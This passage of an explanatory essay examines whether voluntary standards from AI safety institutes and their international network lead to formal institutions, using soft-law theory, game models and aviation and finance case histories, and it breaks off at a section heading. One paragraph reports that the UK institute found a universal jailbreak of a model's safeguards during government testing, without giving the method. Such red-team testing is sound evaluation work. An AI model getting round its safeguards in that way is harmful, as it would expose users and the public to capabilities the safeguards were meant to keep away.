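# International AI safety institutes without binding authority: do voluntary standards lead to formal institutions?

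## Non-binding standards and the AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical office that evaluates advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. By the end of that year, nine countries and the European Union had linked their institutes, or similar offices, in an international network. The institutes publish their findings and methods and recommend practices. Apart from the European Commission's AI Office, which can also enforce a law, neither the institutes nor the network can order a company to do anything.

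Many international bodies started from a similar position. Some later acquired a treaty, a permanent staff or inspectors. Others kept issuing recommendations for decades, or faded. In some cases a legislature made a voluntary text law, but the group that wrote it did not change. Asking whether voluntary AI standards will lead to a formal central institution requires terms that distinguish these paths.

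### Recommendations, standards and rules

Bicycle helmets illustrate the difference between a recommendation, a standard and a rule. A doctors' association that urges cyclists to wear helmets is making a recommendation. An engineering body sets a standard when it publishes a test in which a helmet is dropped from a stated height and the force that reaches the head must stay below a limit. Manufacturers can check their helmets against the standard, but they don't have to. A law that fines shops for selling helmets that fail the test is a rule, and it may use the test without changing its wording.

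The legislature has binding authority, the legal power to impose an obligation and attach a penalty to its breach, and the engineers do not. Bodies without that power produce what is usually called soft law. Thuerer (2009), in *Soft Law*, counted codes of conduct, recommendations and the resolutions of international organisations among its forms, and described them as more than policy statements but less than law in the strict sense. Lawyers disagree about exactly what the term covers. Gruchalla-Wesierski, in *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, included legal instruments that leave the party a great deal of discretion. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, looked at the rulings of international tribunals, which bind the parties to a dispute but are only non-binding interpretations of the law for everyone else. A narrow definition is enough for the AI institutes: standards,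 guidelines or pledges that states or firms have no legal duty to follow, although others expect them to.

Harmonisation means making rules or methods alike across countries. A treaty can do this by obligation. Soft harmonisation does it through non-binding standards.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The labels "binding" and "non-binding" are too coarse for most international arrangements. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales instead, each of which can vary independently of the others. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have given third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

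The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a mission's archives inviolable at any time and in any place, which puts that article near the top of the obligation scale. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, is near the bottom, as its signatories specified that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty. Treaties with escape clauses fall in between, as do treaties that are binding in form but require very little. For example, the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances. An aggrieved state can make legal claims and seek legal remedies if an agreement is binding, but otherwise it can only complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues left it to later research whether this difference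 changes behaviour much, but they observed that governments word their agreements with great care, which suggests that governments believe it does.

Legal theorists use "standard" for a vague requirement (do not drive recklessly) and "rule" for a precise one (do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour). The sense relevant to the institutes is the one used in engineering and AI testing, where a standard is a technical specification, and usually a precise one. Precision matters more between states than within them because few international courts exist to settle what a vague phrase means, so where there is no court, the governments under an obligation mostly interpret it themselves.

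Delegation ranges from weak to strong on two scales. The scale for resolving disputes runs from purely political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts whose decisions are binding. The scale for making and applying rules runs from a forum for negotiation through recommendations, monitoring with publicity, and coordination standards to binding regulations with central enforcement.

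Abbott and colleagues reduced each scale to high or low, which gives eight combinations. They ordered these roughly from most to least legalized and warned against reading the order strictly.

| Example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
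| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Agenda 21, the UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| World Bank; UN specialised agencies | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Technical standards; Helsinki Final Act | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

A detailed test method from an AI safety institute belongs with the technical standards, because it is precise and optional and nobody is in charge of applying it. The scales deliberately do not measure how strict a rule is or whether anyone complies with it. An arrangement can therefore move up the table without any change in conduct, and Abbott and colleagues did not claim that a higher position is better.

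### What can become of a voluntary standard

Gruchalla-Wesierski argued that the mere presence of soft law promotes a trend towards the "hardening" of international relations. If that were generally true, voluntary AI standards would mostly need time to become binding. Abbott and colleagues took no position on whether legalization tends to increase, and their examples are mixed. The ozone regime became more legalized, the whaling regime stayed at about the same level while its substance changed, and legalization declined when exchange rates moved from fixed to floating.

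The ozone case is also weaker support for gradual hardening than it first appears, because the 1985 convention was already a binding treaty and the Montreal Protocol mainly added precision two years later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a better precedent. It began as an aspirational text backed by weak institutions, and states later wrote many of its ideas into a binding covenant on civil and political rights, with modest machinery for implementing it.

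Even a clear case of hardening leaves open who holds the authority afterwards. Convergence of content means that rules or test methods in different countries become alike, whoever issues them. Centralisation means that authority moves from separate national bodies to one common body. It depends on delegation, which *The Concept of International Delegation* defines as a grant of authority by states. Either can happen without the other. According to Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, Japan modelled its guidelines on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two countries' texts became more alike, but Japan gave up no authority. The IMF, by contrast, is a central body with real discretion, but its members promise so little about their domestic policies that those policies can remain very different.

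Voluntary standards and the bodies behind them can end up in four ways.

A loose group formalises when it acquires a charter, legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name), a secretariat or powers. It can acquire these separately. A group that rents an office and hires ten staff has formalised a little, but it has not centralised authority if its members keep all of theirs.

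A voluntary standard hardens by reference when it becomes enforceable because a law, treaty or contract written by someone else refers to it. The helmet law is one example. Another is the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples, which become legally binding when the Bank incorporates them in a loan agreement. Whoever wrote the standard may gain no power from this and may not have wanted it to become binding.

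A body can also simply continue as a voluntary one, issuing standards that members apply without a legal duty.

A voluntary body can also stall, continuing to exist or meet while its standards stop developing or drop out of use. Outsiders can easily mistake this for healthy voluntary work, since both produce meetings and communiqués. Better signs of health are whether new standards appear and whether anybody uses them.

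More than one of these can happen to the same body. For example, a national law might adopt a body's test method in the same year that the body stops doing anything useful.

### The national institutes

Iyer listed three functions of the early institutes, summarising a comparison by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest. The functions are research on AI risks and how to reduce them, work on standards, and cooperation between governments, industry and universities. Being part of a government helps an institute get access to the leading models. The institute also needs good relations with the companies that own those models, and critics worry that this closeness could compromise its independence.

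The British body is now called the AI Security Institute. Its work on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows what such an office can do and the limits of its influence. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute judged the model the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks. It also tested the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users away from those capabilities, and with six hours of expert work it found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and went ahead with the release, although the institute could not properly run tests to verify the final configuration. Companies give the institute access voluntarily and have no obligation to act on its findings. Its expertise still has some value in diplomacy. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered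 it in support of an international appeal on AI security, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The American counterpart has had three names. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump had told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", an order that Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. The latest change altered the vocabulary far more than the job. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, closely follow those of 2025:

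- to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing
- to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- to assess foreign systems, including for back doors
- to help industry develop voluntary standards

Nearly everything the US government has built around the centre is described as voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In August the White House finalized a set of tests, also voluntary, for the hacking abilities of the most advanced US models. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) notes that a White House official gave no immediate details of the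 metrics or of how the government would report results.

The centre is small and, by late 2026, in some difficulty. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months in the job, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question test that Scale AI developed with the centre and released in October. It tests how models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

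AP compared the centre with the US road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. The centre also runs tests, but it no longer reliably publishes the results and cannot prescribe standards. A draft bill from June 2026 would partly change this by formally authorising the centre, giving it $100 million a year and having it license the private auditors that frontier developers (those building the most capable general-purpose models) would have to hire. This would formalise the centre's role at the national level, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* predicted strong opposition from House Democrats and reported scepticism among Republican leaders.

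The US government does not leave releases entirely to the companies, however. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, a decision made by its cyber policy and science policy offices. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called the result a de facto licensing regime and noted that it had no defined benchmark for when a model is safe to release. So in the clearest American case of compulsion so far, the president's own staff acted without a published standard.

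### The Network and the AI Office

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part both in its own right and through the EU. China and India are not members.

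The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and the Network as a forum. It lists four areas of work: research, testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members "intend" and "plan" to do this work, and the statement qualifies all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". On the three scales, the statement has low obligation, low precision and almost no delegation, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table with the Group of 7. A testing method that the members agree on could be far more precise and belong one row higher, among the technical standards.

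The AI Office is the exception among the members because it helps to enforce a binding regulation, the EU's AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply.

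These powers reach American and Asian developers only because those developers sell in Europe, and the Network does not extend them. The Commission cannot use its membership to make the Japanese or Kenyan institute act on a European finding, and a test method agreed in the Network binds a company in Europe only if European law gives it that effect. The Network's European member regulates general-purpose models, while NIST gives the US centre, also a member, the task of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments.

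## Theory: when voluntary standards hold and when they need enforcement

The Network's institutes issued a mission statement, although their governments could have negotiated a treaty. States often choose soft law like this over binding agreements, and Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, sorted the explanations into three camps. Legal positivists, for whom law is binding by definition, regard soft law as second best and useful mainly as a step towards a treaty. Rationalists treat hard and soft law as tools with different strengths, which states pick to suit their interests. Constructivists think that states partly form their interests by dealing with each other, and they often favour soft law because it lets governments talk without worrying about litigation.

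### Why states choose soft law

In an influential rationalist account, which Shaffer and Pollack summarize, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that soft law is easier to negotiate. States bargain hard over a text that will bind them, and a treaty may then need approval from a parliament or the US Senate. These difficulties grow with the number of parties, and also when the facts are uncertain or the gains would be uneven.

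Soft law also lets a government keep more sovereignty, meaning control over issues it regards as its own. This matters for AI testing because an institute that measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon is doing work that bears on national security.

The remaining reason is uncertainty. A treaty is slow to amend, so a government that signs one before it understands the problem may be stuck with the wrong rule. It can drop a bad voluntary test much more easily. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen applied this argument to AI in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, arguing that soft law lets states try out commitments before formalising them. They would have preferred a treaty but thought AI governance could not wait for one.

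A binding promise is more believable than a voluntary one because breaking it brings greater legal penalties or damage to reputation. It can also give people a law to invoke against their own government, and a court can settle questions that the drafters did not foresee. States therefore tend to accept binding agreements where cooperation is very valuable and other states are strongly tempted to cheat.

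Abbott and Snidal wrote that states sometimes design soft law as "a way station to harder legalization", but that it is often preferable on its own terms. A voluntary body that never becomes a formal institution has therefore not necessarily failed.

### A game in which the standard enforces itself

Whether a voluntary standard survives depends largely on the behaviour it calls for. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott, 2000) observes that some standards coordinate behaviour while others limit it, and that the two kinds of problem lead to different governance arrangements. Two simple games show why the arrangements differ.

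Suppose two states must each pick a format for reporting the results of AI tests. If they pick the same format, each can use the other's results and each earns 3. If the formats differ, both earn 0. Once both use format A, a state that switches to B on its own falls from 3 to 0. Neither has a reason to cheat, so the standard is self-enforcing and needs no inspector or court.

This version leaves out that states usually care which standard wins. Suppose the state whose own format prevails earns 4 and the other earns 2, because the other's companies have to rewrite their software. Both still do better by matching than by not matching, so an agreement holds once they have made it, but the difficulty is reaching one. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to holiday together but disagree about whether to go to the mountains or the beach.

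Stephen Krasner, whose work Shaffer and Pollack draw on, argued that power settles such disputes. A strong state can decide who takes part in the talks. It can dictate the rules, for example by adopting its own format first and leaving the others to follow. It can also use threats and promises in another field, such as trade. Everyone complies with the resulting standard, including some who did not want it.

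### A game in which cheating pays

Now suppose the standard asks both states to delay releasing new AI models until they have tested them. Each state can delay or rush. The payoffs in each round are as follows, with state A's first.

| | B delays | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns more by rushing (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. If they play once, both rush and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had delayed.

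Repetition can change this. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. A government that expects to lose office soon, or thinks the race is nearly over, has a low d. Let p be the chance that somebody detects a rush. Both states delay until somebody detects a rush, and then both rush in every later round.

A state that always delays earns 3 now, 3d from the next round, 3d² from the one after, and so on, for a total of 3/(1 − d).

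A state that rushes once earns 5 now. With probability p the other side finds out, and from the next round on the state earns 1 per round, worth 1/(1 − d). With probability 1 − p nobody notices and the state goes back to earning 3, worth 3/(1 − d). Since all of this starts one round later, it counts only d times as much. Rushing is therefore worth

5 + d[p + 3(1 − p)]/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if 3/(1 − d) is at least as large. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

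3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d(3 − 2p),

which simplifies to

d(1 + p) ≥ 1.

If detection is certain, restraint holds when d is at least 0.5. If p is 0.25, d must be at least 0.8. If nobody can ever detect a rush, restraint fails, because d would have to be at least 1 and it is always below 1. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to rush in every round until it is caught.

A body that can only measure may therefore determine whether governments hold back or race. For two governments with a d of 0.6, delaying is worth 7.5 each. When p is 0.25, rushing is worth 8.75, so they rush. If a testing body made detection certain, rushing would be worth only 6.5 and they would delay. The body cannot punish a government that rushes, but the other government can by rushing too, and it has reason to because rushing would then earn it 1 and delaying would earn it 0.

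The argument so far depends on the rusher losing something when the other side responds. Suppose instead that rushing first gives a lasting lead, so the rusher still gets more than 1 per round after both sides have started to rush. The table gives the lowest d at which restraint holds.

| Rusher's payoff per round after detection | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lasting lead) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
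| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | never | never | never |

In the bottom row, a state that rushes earns 5 once and 3 in every later round, so it does better than a state that earns 3 throughout, whether or not anyone detects the rush. Better measurement would not deter rushing here, and only a penalty would. Rushing gains 2, so the penalty would have to be at least 2 if detection is certain, or at least 8 if p is 0.25. Someone would also have to enforce it against a state that had just pulled ahead.

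The model also assumes that tests never raise false alarms. If they wrongly reported a rush in one round out of twenty, restraint would collapse after twenty rounds on average, even if nobody cheated. A real agreement would therefore need a milder response than permanent rushing, and that would deter cheating less. Another assumption is that a state cannot work out from its own losses that the other one rushed.

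The most serious assumption may be that there are only two players. With ten members, a state that abandons restraint to punish one cheater also hurts the eight that complied. Members may also disagree about who should bear the burden of responding.

James Fearon, another of the theorists whom Shaffer and Pollack discuss, argued that states face both problems in almost every international agreement, since they first bargain over the terms and then have to enforce them. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach, because they will live with the terms for longer.

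In the format game, with a discount factor (d) of 0.8, accepting the rival's format now is worth 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10. Going without a common format for three rounds and then getting one's own is worth 10.24. A state this patient will therefore hold out for up to three rounds if it expects its rival to give way. Soft law makes the bargaining easier because states can leave it later, but that also makes it less useful for enforcement.

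### Do states break promises on purpose?

Voluntary standards need very little enforcement if most agreements resemble the format game, but if most resemble the testing game, they need a way to detect violations and some consequence for them. International lawyers and political scientists argued about this in the 1990s, mostly using treaties as evidence. *Paths to Compliance* (2003) described the two sides as enforcement theorists, who favor monitoring and sanctions to secure compliance, and management theorists, who favor solving problems and building capacity.

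In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued for managing compliance. They thought wilful violation was rare and gave three more common reasons for apparent breaches. Treaty language is ambiguous, so parties can disagree in good faith about what they promised. Some governments lack the money, staff or expertise to comply. Large social or economic changes also take time, so what looks like a breach at a given moment may only be a delay.

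Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, for example, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of those that failed to report were developing countries. An expert group concluded that they lacked the knowledge and technical expertise to collect the data, a problem that fines would not have solved.

Chayes and Chayes also argued that a regime does not need perfect compliance. American drivers exceed the speed limit by perhaps ten miles an hour on average, and the police mostly leave them alone. Similarly, the United States accused the Soviet Union of many arms control violations but did not seriously try to withdraw from the treaties. One was a radar at Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from where the missile defence treaty allowed it, which many people regarded as a deliberate breach. The treaty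 stayed in force, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but doubted that this meant much, because states can sign treaties that ask little of them. They compared this to a school board member who cuts the orchestra's rehearsals, finds no more wrong notes at its concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

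On this view, the key factor is the depth of an agreement, which Downs and colleagues measured by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even if one violation ends cooperation for ever and d is 0.95, the deepest cut the states can sustain is about 37 per cent.

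The same is true of the testing game. If the loss from delay were small enough that rushing yielded 3.5 instead of 5, a d of 0.5 would sustain restraint even with a detection rate of 0.25. An observer would see near-perfect compliance despite weak monitoring, and might wrongly conclude that the same monitoring would be enough for a more demanding standard.

The arms control treaties of the Cold War fit this argument fairly well. SALT II, the 1979 agreement on strategic weapons, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms fit it less well, because they required real cuts but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done otherwise. This may be right, but it also conveniently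 sets aside the most important exceptions.

The two sides interpret some of the same cases in opposite ways. Chayes and Chayes treated the ozone regime as a success for starting small, since its members began with no substantive obligations, then agreed to a 50 per cent cut and, in 1990, to a complete phase-out. Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the reductions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. They cited research finding that the Protocol formalised cuts polluters were already prepared to make.

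Oil tankers are a better test, because the rules changed while the industry stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. It then began to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, although owners had good reason not to install them. Management theorists credited transparency, since an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. But a ship without the right certificate also risked exclusion from port or detention, and a day's detention cost about $20,000. The case supports both transparency and the threat of penalties as explanations, and it does not show that transparency alone would have been enough.

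This is directly relevant to bodies that only measure. Chayes and Chayes argued in related work that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because the cheat expects to gain less. Downs and colleagues answered that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. The testing game supports their view, since detection has no effect in it unless the other state responds. However, the response need not come from a central authority, and Downs and colleagues themselves suspected that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised.

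Neither side could prove its general claim. Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that nobody can measure the overall rate of compliance, because it is unclear how to weigh, for example, Iraq's consistent respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They called the tendency to comply a background assumption that is useful for anyone trying to make treaties work. Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, although governments know much less about how to cause such changes.

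Kingsbury raised a more basic objection, that "compliance" has no meaning without a prior theory of what law is. The problem is worse for voluntary standards, which create no legal duty. A state can also comply with a rule that achieves nothing. Chayes and Chayes noted that whaling nations kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

High adherence to a voluntary AI standard is therefore weak evidence by itself. One would also need to know what developers would have done without the standard and how much it cost them to follow it.

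### Soft law against hard law, and the role of powerful states

Most of this literature assumes that soft law either substitutes for hard law or prepares the way for it. Shaffer and Pollack showed that states also use each to undermine the other. A government that dislikes a binding rule but cannot get the parties to change it can promote a conflicting standard elsewhere.

The method works because many international problems fall under several bodies at once, and no higher authority settles conflicts between them. States choose the forum whose members, voting rules or subject suit them best. For example, a trade ministry would rather discuss food safety at a trade organisation, while an environment ministry would prefer another forum. Shaffer and Pollack's main example was the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods.

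Such rivalry changes the bodies involved. When negotiators know that a voluntary standard may gain force through a link to another regime, they bargain over it as if it were a treaty. The body that wrote the standard then loses the informality that made it useful, and can find it harder to produce another. Meanwhile, the binding rule becomes less certain because a rival text casts doubt on its meaning.

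Something similar could happen with the EU's AI Act. A shared voluntary test method could help the Commission apply the Act, but a looser method, promoted as the international norm, could help a government argue that the Act is too strict.

Daniel Drezner, whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, put even more weight on power. He called a concert of great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance of any transnational issue. In the regulatory disputes that Shaffer and Pollack discussed, the United States and the EU mattered most. For frontier AI, the most important powers would surely include China, which is outside the Network.

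Drezner's condition is very strong because it is meant to be both necessary and sufficient. If it is necessary, a large group of smaller states cannot make up for a missing great power. Its sufficiency is harder to accept because, as Shaffer and Pollack argued, weaker states can resist carrying out an agreement at home even when the United States and the EU agree on it.

### When a voluntary body should formalise

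These writers mostly explained how states choose and keep agreements, not when a voluntary body will formalise, so the following predictions are inferences from their arguments.

- If members only need a common format, they may set up a secretariat to maintain it, but they have no use for penalties. The conflict should come before they adopt the format and largely stop afterwards.
- If members are tempted to cheat, they have most to gain from inspectors when they care enough about the future to hold back under good detection but not under poor detection. They need penalties as well if a cheat keeps its lead after discovery.
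- On Abbott and Snidal's account, states accept binding rules once they understand the problem, and when both the gains from cooperation and the temptation to cheat are large. Until then they may keep the body voluntary for as long as it suits them.
- Constructivists expect members to agree on binding rules after peer review, shared benchmarks and repeated contact have brought their views together. Convergence of content should come first and formal powers later.
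- Shaffer and Pollack expect voluntary standards to develop into binding ones where powerful states agree. Where they disagree about who should bear the costs, rival standards should appear, and work inside the existing body should become more contentious.
- On Drezner's account, great-power agreement has to come first, and a body without it will not govern effectively however well it is organised.

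Chayes and Chayes and their critics disagree most about a voluntary body that begins to ask for something burdensome, such as a six-month delay before each release. On the management view, the body can start with light obligations and tighten them as it gains experience. It would need reporting, technical help and a way to settle disputes long before it needed sanctions. Downs and colleagues would expect it to need stronger enforcement at about the time its demands become burdensome. Without stronger enforcement, members would break the standard or weaken it, or those willing to enforce it would form a smaller group. A body that never asks for anything burdensome could remain voluntary indefinitely, with excellent compliance.

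## Case histories: voluntary bodies that became formal and ones that stalled

Governments have set up many bodies that could recommend but not compel, and their histories offer some test of these predictions. The eight cases here range from a group of aviation regulators formed in 1970 to an AI partnership that lasted four years.

### Aviation: the Joint Aviation Authorities

Before 1970, an aircraft built in one European country could face separate certification tests in each of the others. As David Learmount explained in *Flight International*, manufacturers could end up building a different version for each country. National regulators therefore formed the Joint Airworthiness Authorities, later the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), to agree on common standards. The standards first covered airworthiness and maintenance, then flight operations and crew licensing.

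The JAA could not make anyone follow these standards, which became law in a country only when that country adopted them. It also could not issue certificates on its members' behalf (Ratajczyk, 2014, *Regional aviation safety organisations*). In the Cyprus Agreement of 1990, the members promised to respect the standards. They also had a commercial reason to do so, because an organisation that repeatedly failed to apply the standards could lose mutual recognition, the arrangement under which other countries accepted its approvals.

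The work was highly technical. According to Schout's *Framework for assessing the added value of an EU agency* (2011), a core group of 20 senior national experts put pairs of specialists from different countries in charge of each topic. They usually gave governments and industry three months to comment before finalising a standard. Participating experts estimated that a finished measure drew only 10 to 20 complaints on average.

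The pressure for change came from the EU's single aviation market, which governments had been opening up since 1988. In 1991 the EU began to write JAA standards into its own law. This hardening by reference worked badly. Technicians from the national authorities agreed on a standard in the JAA, and then transport ministry officials renegotiated it in an EU committee. Schout's interviewees said EU law could still contain version 3 of the standards when the JAA had reached version 12. The Commission was unlikely to take a government to court over a rule the experts had long since replaced. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000), some interested parties also used the EU committee procedure to reopen questions the JAA had settled.

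Several groups wanted a stronger body, for different reasons. In December 1992 the JAA's board met Europe's aviation associations, which considered a single airworthiness organisation urgent. The European Parliament called for one several times. The transport ministries disliked the JAA because their own technicians were making European agreements without considering wider political interests, such as the social and environmental effects of aviation.

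The first plan was a treaty with the JAA members outside the EU, which EU ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate in July 1998. Commission officials drafted a convention for an international organisation whose rules would apply directly in every member country. However, some governments would have had to change their constitutions, and nobody knew whether the national parliaments would accept such a wide transfer of power. In June 2000 the ministers gave up on the treaty and asked for an EU agency.

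The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* (2002) created the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in July 2002. EASA opened in September 2003, 33 years after the founding of the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) and almost 11 years after the meeting with industry. The JAA closed in June 2009, according to SKYbrary's *European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)*.

EASA received legal personality and the power to approve aircraft designs for the whole EU. It could suspend or revoke an approval, audit the organisations it certified and inspect how national authorities applied the rules, but it could not make general law. Under the Meroni doctrine, from a 1950s European court case, EU institutions can give an agency clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion. EASA therefore drafts the rules and the Commission or the legislature adopts them. EASA also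 issues its own detailed specifications. These are formally non-binding, but Schout's interviewees described this soft law as "quite hard", and a manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft without a certificate.

National governments also kept considerable control. Each has a seat on EASA's management board. The board made the agency hire experts from the national authorities at high fees and kept certificate prices low to help industry. EASA lost money and became overloaded. Schout concluded that it remained in many ways a network of national authorities.

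The transfer of authority also covered fewer countries than the voluntary body had. By 1999 the JAA had 19 full members and 10 countries waiting to join, many of them outside the EU. When EASA opened, Flight International reported that the JAA countries outside the EU would still have to write the rules into their own law.

EASA and Schout disagree about whether the JAA was replaced because voluntary cooperation had failed. EASA argues that countries interpreted the common standards differently, which made regulation less efficient and raised costs. Schout found the criticism of the JAA largely unjustified, noting that EASA took over its standards more or less word for word. Neither source is neutral, since EASA is describing its predecessor and many of Schout's interviewees had worked with the JAA. But the difference in versions is hard to blame on the JAA, which was the faster of the two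 bodies. Partial hardening had created a problem that the EU could solve either by slowing the experts down or by bringing them inside its own system.

### Finance: the EU's committees of supervisors

In the early 2000s the EU set up three committees of national financial supervisors: CESR for securities markets, CEBS for banks, and CEIOPS for insurers and pension funds. They advised the Commission, wrote guidelines and tried to make supervision more consistent across countries, but they had no power to make binding decisions.

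This mattered in the financial crisis of 2008. The *de Larosière report*, written for the Commission in February 2009 by a group of experts under the former IMF head Jacques de Larosière, criticised the committees for failing to agree on and carry out common decisions about money-market funds or short-selling (betting that a share price will fall). It also criticised their peer reviews, then at an early stage, as ineffective. Supervisors were often unwilling to speak frankly to each other about weak banks in their own countries. Iceland's banks had opened large branches abroad, but the host countries could do little to challenge the Icelandic supervisor's decisions.

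De Larosière's group attributed the committees' slowness to their lack of legal powers. Because the committees could not take decisions, they had never developed the attitude or procedures for taking them quickly. The group added that poor supervision was not a primary cause of the crisis and that its diagnosis was easy to make with hindsight.

The committees helped bring about their own replacement. They told the group that their advisory mandate would severely limit further work, and in a joint contribution CESR, CEBS and CEIOPS supported independent authorities with a key role in technical rules. The Czech National Bank, a member of all three, dissented. Political support came quickly. The European Commission (2009) reported broad agreement on the aims when finance ministers and central bank governors met in Prague in April, and according to EU Monitor, the heads of government endorsed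 three new authorities on 19 June.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, the European Banking Authority and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority opened in January 2011, less than two years after the report and about ten years after the creation of CESR, the oldest committee. The authorities can settle some disputes between national supervisors with a binding decision. They can also draft technical standards, which become law if the Commission adopts them. The final compromise added tasks such as prohibiting or restricting certain financial products (Institut Delors, 2018). The authorities have further powers in an emergency, but only after the EU's governments have declared one.

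National supervisors kept most day-to-day supervision. The main exception was credit rating agencies, which the securities authority began to supervise directly in 2011. According to Institut Delors, the old committees had worked fairly independently of the Commission, while the new authorities, though more powerful, came under its control.

A voluntary body can become formal and still lose the most important job to another institution, as the banking authority did in the next large transfer of power. De Larosière's group had considered letting the European Central Bank supervise individual banks but rejected the idea, partly because it could endanger the central bank's independence. After the euro crisis, governments gave it that role anyway, and in November 2014 it took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks.

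### How often European networks become agencies

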